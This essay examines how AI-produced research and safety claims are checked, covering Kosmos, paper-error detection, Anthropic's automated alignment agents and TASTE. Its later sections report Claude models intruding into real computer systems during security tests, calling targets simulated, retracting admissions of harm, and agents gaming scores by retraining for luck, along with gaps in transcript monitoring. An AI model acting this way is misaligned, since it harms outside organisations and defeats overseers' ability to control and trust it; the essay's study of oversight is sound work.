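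Sakana's reviewer sees only the final paper. Yamada and colleagues chose this to make the comparison with human reviewers fair, since they usually see only the paper too. But a developer who wants to know whether a result is real has no reason to limit the reviewer in this way. The AI Scientist repeats some experiments with different random starting values, which helps to expose a gain that came from a lucky start. If the repeats use the same test data, though, they would not show whether the gain came from choosing the version that happened to suit that data.

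### How scientists graded Kosmos

Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific described in November 2025, works on data that scientists have already collected. It receives a dataset and a research goal, alternates for up to 12 hours between analysing the data and reading papers, and writes reports in which every statement cites code or a publication.

In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025), scientists graded 102 statements from three of the AI system's reports. A statement counted as accurate if the scientist could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they couldn't just follow its reasoning. Blind re-execution applies the same principle to software vulnerabilities.

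The published percentages imply the following counts. The intervals treat each statement as independent.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

Interpretation, where Kosmos combines its results with the literature, is the weakest category and has the fewest statements. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Errors also add up over a whole report. Each discovery rests on about 25 claims, so at the overall error rate about five would be wrong.

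The developers chose three "representative" reports instead of drawing them at random, and statements from one report can share a mistake, so the true intervals are wider than those in the table. Some grades also reflect help that a reader of the original report would not have had. If a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it or supplied more information and asked for a definite verdict.

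#### What reproducing an analysis confirms

If a scientist repeats an analysis and gets the same answer, Kosmos is unlikely to have made a coding error or invented the number, but the data could still be unsuitable for the question.

In one case, the developers gave Kosmos measurements from the brains of cooled mice, which an outside group had already analysed but not yet published. Kosmos's estimates for the 15 most affected substances matched the group's almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Both analyses concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't settle this. The measurements show how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brains were producing it, so reproducing Kosmos's numbers would not provide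 evidence for that conclusion.

The team also used its own software to confirm some discoveries. For two of them, Edison's data analysis agent tested the claim five times on the original dataset, and every run supported it. Because Kosmos relies on the same kind of agent, and the agent had been told the expected result, the five runs are closer to one check repeated than to five independent checks. Tests on other datasets are better evidence, even with the same agent. One of the claims was that ageing neurons in mice show more "eat me" signals to the brain's immune cells. All five runs on a second set of mouse data supported it, as did four of five on data from people with Alzheimer's disease.

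A statement can also be accurate without being worth knowing. Kosmos tends to invent unusual measures that are statistically sound but hard to interpret, and the grades don't reflect whether it chose the right analyses. According to Mitchener and colleagues, no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, so scientists have to review the reports themselves.

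### A model that looks for mistakes in published papers

An AI system can also produce findings about other people's research. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 machine-learning papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. One GPT-5 call looked for mistakes, and a second tried to remove false positives. The system flagged at least one mistake in 99% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper.

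To measure precision, the researchers randomly picked 60 papers in which the system had flagged a potentially serious mistake. They checked all 316 flags in those papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The confirmed mistakes included a published theorem for which one reviewer constructed a counterexample, and an error in another paper that invalidated three of its four main theoretical results.

The experts were the study's own authors, who reviewed only what their system had flagged. A stricter test would have mixed in unflagged passages without marking which were which. Every paper in the sample had at least one flag for something serious, so the precision for other papers could be higher or lower.

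Many of the false positives came from the software that converts a PDF into text. In one paper it dropped a square root sign, so the checker read a correct formula as a wrong one. The reviewers of OpenAI's ten mathematical results made the same kind of mistake when their software dropped a bar over a symbol. Unusual notation also misled the checker, even when the paper defined it clearly.

#### Estimating what it missed

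Nobody knows how many mistakes the 2,500 papers contain, so Bianchi and colleagues estimated the system's sensitivity by planting errors in five of their own papers. They made three altered copies of each paper, with six errors in every copy. The system caught an average of 60% of the 90 planted errors over three runs. Its detection rate was highest for mathematical errors (67%) and lowest for wrong cross-references (54%).

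If both rates applied to all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 4.7 × 0.832 ÷ 0.6, or 6.5 mistakes. This is only an illustration because the researchers chose the planted errors. Real mistakes have already escaped the authors and peer reviewers, so they may be harder to spot. If so, the system misses more than 40% of them.

The system correctly repaired 157 of 240 genuine mistakes, or 65%. The abstract reports correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but that percentage counts only the 207 for which the system proposed a fix and leaves out the 33 for which it proposed none.

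### Alignment research with a score to improve

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some alignment failures are hard to define, but others have public benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten of the failures that have benchmarks. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to make small open models less prone to failures such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and leaking private information.

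Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model refused 40% of harmful requests before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 45 of the 60 missing percentage points, or 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if even one benchmark score does not improve.

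An agent that can see its score may find ways to raise it without making the model any safer. The study had several defences against this.

| Check | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A separate program scores the trained model, and the agents never see the test questions | Training on the answers |
| A hidden benchmark that the agents don't know exists | Gains limited to the benchmarks they were trying to improve |
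| Conversations in which another model invents new situations and grades the behaviour, using a tool called Petri | Gains limited to benchmark-style questions |
| Repeating the training on models up to 4.7 times larger | Methods that work only on one small model |
| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Safety gained by damaging the model |
| A written description of the method, frozen before training | Explanations made up to fit the result |

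For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In the Petri conversations, the selected methods improved behaviour in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so it is no longer an independent test of those methods. They did not use the Petri results to make this choice, which makes those results more trustworthy. However, the judge in Petri was a Claude model, so it could make the same mistakes as the agents about what counts as good behaviour.

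The comparison with people lacks this protection. The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers submitted ideas they could not test or revise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

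Anthropic also reports that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the evidence for this is weaker. The capability test allowed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, because a few hundred questions were too few to distinguish such drops from noise. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall and the results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times.

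Agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, according to a later search of the logs, which included their written reasoning. In 26 of those, the agent trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, which is deliberate selection after seeing results. This was visible in the log but not in the frozen description, because the method was the same each time. None of the 39 became a reported method. The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed each case.

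In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%; the released model scored 72%. The agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, and 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts. The result is promising, but it lacks the independent test that the main experiment had.

### Alignment research without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published by Anthropic, tests whether models can judge research ideas without trying them. Experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps the 92 pairs on which they had a strong preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human. Because there are so few pairs, the model's 95% interval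 runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than chance.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might raise both figures. The discussions could also have made the researchers agree more without making them more accurate, as happened when AI reviewers read one another's reviews. TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences and doesn't establish which project would have succeeded.

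The two studies test different abilities. In TASTE, a model chooses once and can't run an experiment to correct its choice. Anthropic's automated researchers didn't need to know in advance which idea was best, because trying a bad one took only half an hour of computation, and the score showed that it was bad. Human judgment about where to start also made little difference. When Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from experienced researchers' ideas, those runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

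Judging ideas in advance becomes more valuable as experiments become slower. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, and others to have no benchmark because nobody has recognised them yet. An agent can't try 150 ideas on problems like these and keep the one with the highest score.

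## Anthropic's review of its own models' incident transcripts

Developers also search records of their models' past actions to find failures that no benchmark covers. In July 2026 Anthropic searched transcripts of its own security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Staff could confirm each incident by reading the transcript, but it was much harder to know how many the search had missed.

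Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs, and staff had identified all three incidents by the day after it began. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

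### The transcripts the first search missed

The July search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic staff came across this set while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months earlier than any in the July report.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the missing transcripts as a separate batch. The agent had apparently never examined them, so even a more accurate evaluator would have missed the incident. It had also gone unnoticed earlier, perhaps because Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

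Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included training runs and many tests unrelated to security. The first stage flagged transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 1.9% of the total. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

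A search like this can miss an incident at three points, so its sensitivity is a product of three shares:

sensitivity = share of incidents in the transcripts searched × share of those that the first stage flags × share of those that the second stage recognises

If each share were 90%, the search would find only 73% of all incidents. Widening the search raises only the first share.

### Estimating how many incidents remain

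The scan found all four known incidents, but four is a very small sample. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. At the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with any sensitivity above about 47%. At 47%, the scan would have missed slightly more than one incident for each one it found.

Even this calculation assumes that the four incidents are typical. All of them happened in security tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Staff also knew about the incidents before running the wider scan. If they used the known cases to decide what the scan should look for, it would find those cases again even if it did badly on other kinds.

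The first search found three incidents, and the second found those three plus one more. The overlap method from the imaginary conference example estimates the total as 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that none remain undiscovered. This result is misleadingly reassuring because both searches relied on AI models to read transcripts, and the estimate doesn't account for incidents that the models in both searches couldn't recognise.

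At least one serious incident was not among the four. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. The wide scan presumably did not cover the transcripts from those tests.

Because incidents are so rare, a random sample would help less here than in Anthropic's vulnerability programme, where 400 extra reviews could greatly narrow the uncertainty. If people read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside and found no incidents, the share containing one could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 472,000 transcripts.

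Planting test incidents would be more practical. If a scan caught all 59 of 59 varied examples, that would show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of incidents of that kind. Real incidents might still be harder to spot than planted ones, as may be true of mistakes in research papers.

Because incidents are so rare, even a low false-positive rate would also create a lot of work for human reviewers. If Claude wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, they would have to read 9,200 false reports to find four incidents, and they may start to dismiss genuine ones. Something similar had already happened with Anthropic's training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. Automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should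 have.

### A model's own account as evidence

Anthropic also had to decide why the models had attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The July report took these statements to reflect what the model believed and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment.

A properly sealed test environment removes most of the danger if a model attacks a real target because it has good reason to think the target is imaginary. But if the model disregards evidence that the target is real, the same problem could appear in other settings.

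By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. Its staff had tested the model's account in several ways.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that the system was real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. This resembles the finding by Khullar and colleagues that models judge the same action differently in a fresh context.

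The gap probably overstates the bias, however. The copies had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access, so they had less reason to suspect a simulation. Staff also asked them directly whether each output came from a real system, while the original model had ignored the question in 27% of cases.

A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the evidence that the systems were real. Staff made that evidence clearer and reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted this way because it believed nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

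The July explanation was partly right. Strong evidence that the target was real had not stopped the model, but when staff added an unambiguous statement that the system was live, it always abandoned its original route. In 22% of reruns, however, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described its answer as private (27% of answers, compared with 13% of ordinary answers). When it admitted some chance of harm and staff asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

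One model's reasoning also misled an automated evaluator that read it, which supports withholding a generator's reasoning from its checker, as blind re-execution does.

Anthropic also had to revise a more hopeful conclusion. In July it had reported that an internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack after realising the target was real. Anthropic had cautiously taken this as a sign that newer models might behave better. When staff reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck, which could not be determined from a single transcript.

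Tests of later models leave some of the same uncertainty. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was a simulation. Because it was one, the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

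Language models graded many of the answers in these experiments, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions than in individual percentages. By that standard, the rerun with stronger evidence supports the new explanation better than the 79% figure does.

### METR's independent investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic had also planned to let METR run the models involved. METR wants outside investigators to be able to do this and to analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

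The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. By 23 November, METR had not listed a report on the incidents among its publications.

METR's freedom to publish has varied between its reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

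The terms for newer work are more generous. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

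A company's power to redact an outside review can matter almost as much as a veto over it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, but readers can't judge for themselves whether the evidence supports those conclusions.

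Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Auditors can verify a company's accounts because accounting has settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same evidence, and other researchers can't find out why if that evidence stays secret.

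### Independence and the developer's advantage

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has no comparable authority, because Anthropic can withdraw its access.

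METR has some protection from commercial pressure. It says that donations fund its work and that it discloses conflicts of interest it can't remove, although AI companies have given it access to their models. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from a later set of models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews make it hard to argue that METR simply approves what Anthropic writes, but they don't answer the objection about authority.

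A company's willingness to grant access can also change. After Anthropic promised evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them the same. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but finds that they fall short of Altman's promise.

Even with full access, METR could not repeat the search by hand. Six people working full-time, each reading one transcript a minute, would need more than 12 years to read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. METR would have to use AI models too, and if it chose Claude, the evaluator would be the same despite the change of organisation. METR would also depend on the developer's records. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that some of the transcripts METR examined during its six-day investigation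 of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI turned out to be false.

Anthropic's staff know the systems better than outsiders do and could run many of the September experiments before METR published anything. Their revised explanation was also less flattering to the company than the original, which makes it easier to believe. An outsider can add most by checking the reassuring claims, such as the claim that 481 million transcripts contained no further serious incidents. METR could do this by planting its own test cases without telling Anthropic what they contain.

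Staff found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, so the prospect of an outside review had already helped once. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can test its explanation of that case without relying on Anthropic or METR. In July it withheld the transcripts of the other incidents to protect the organisations whose systems the models had entered.
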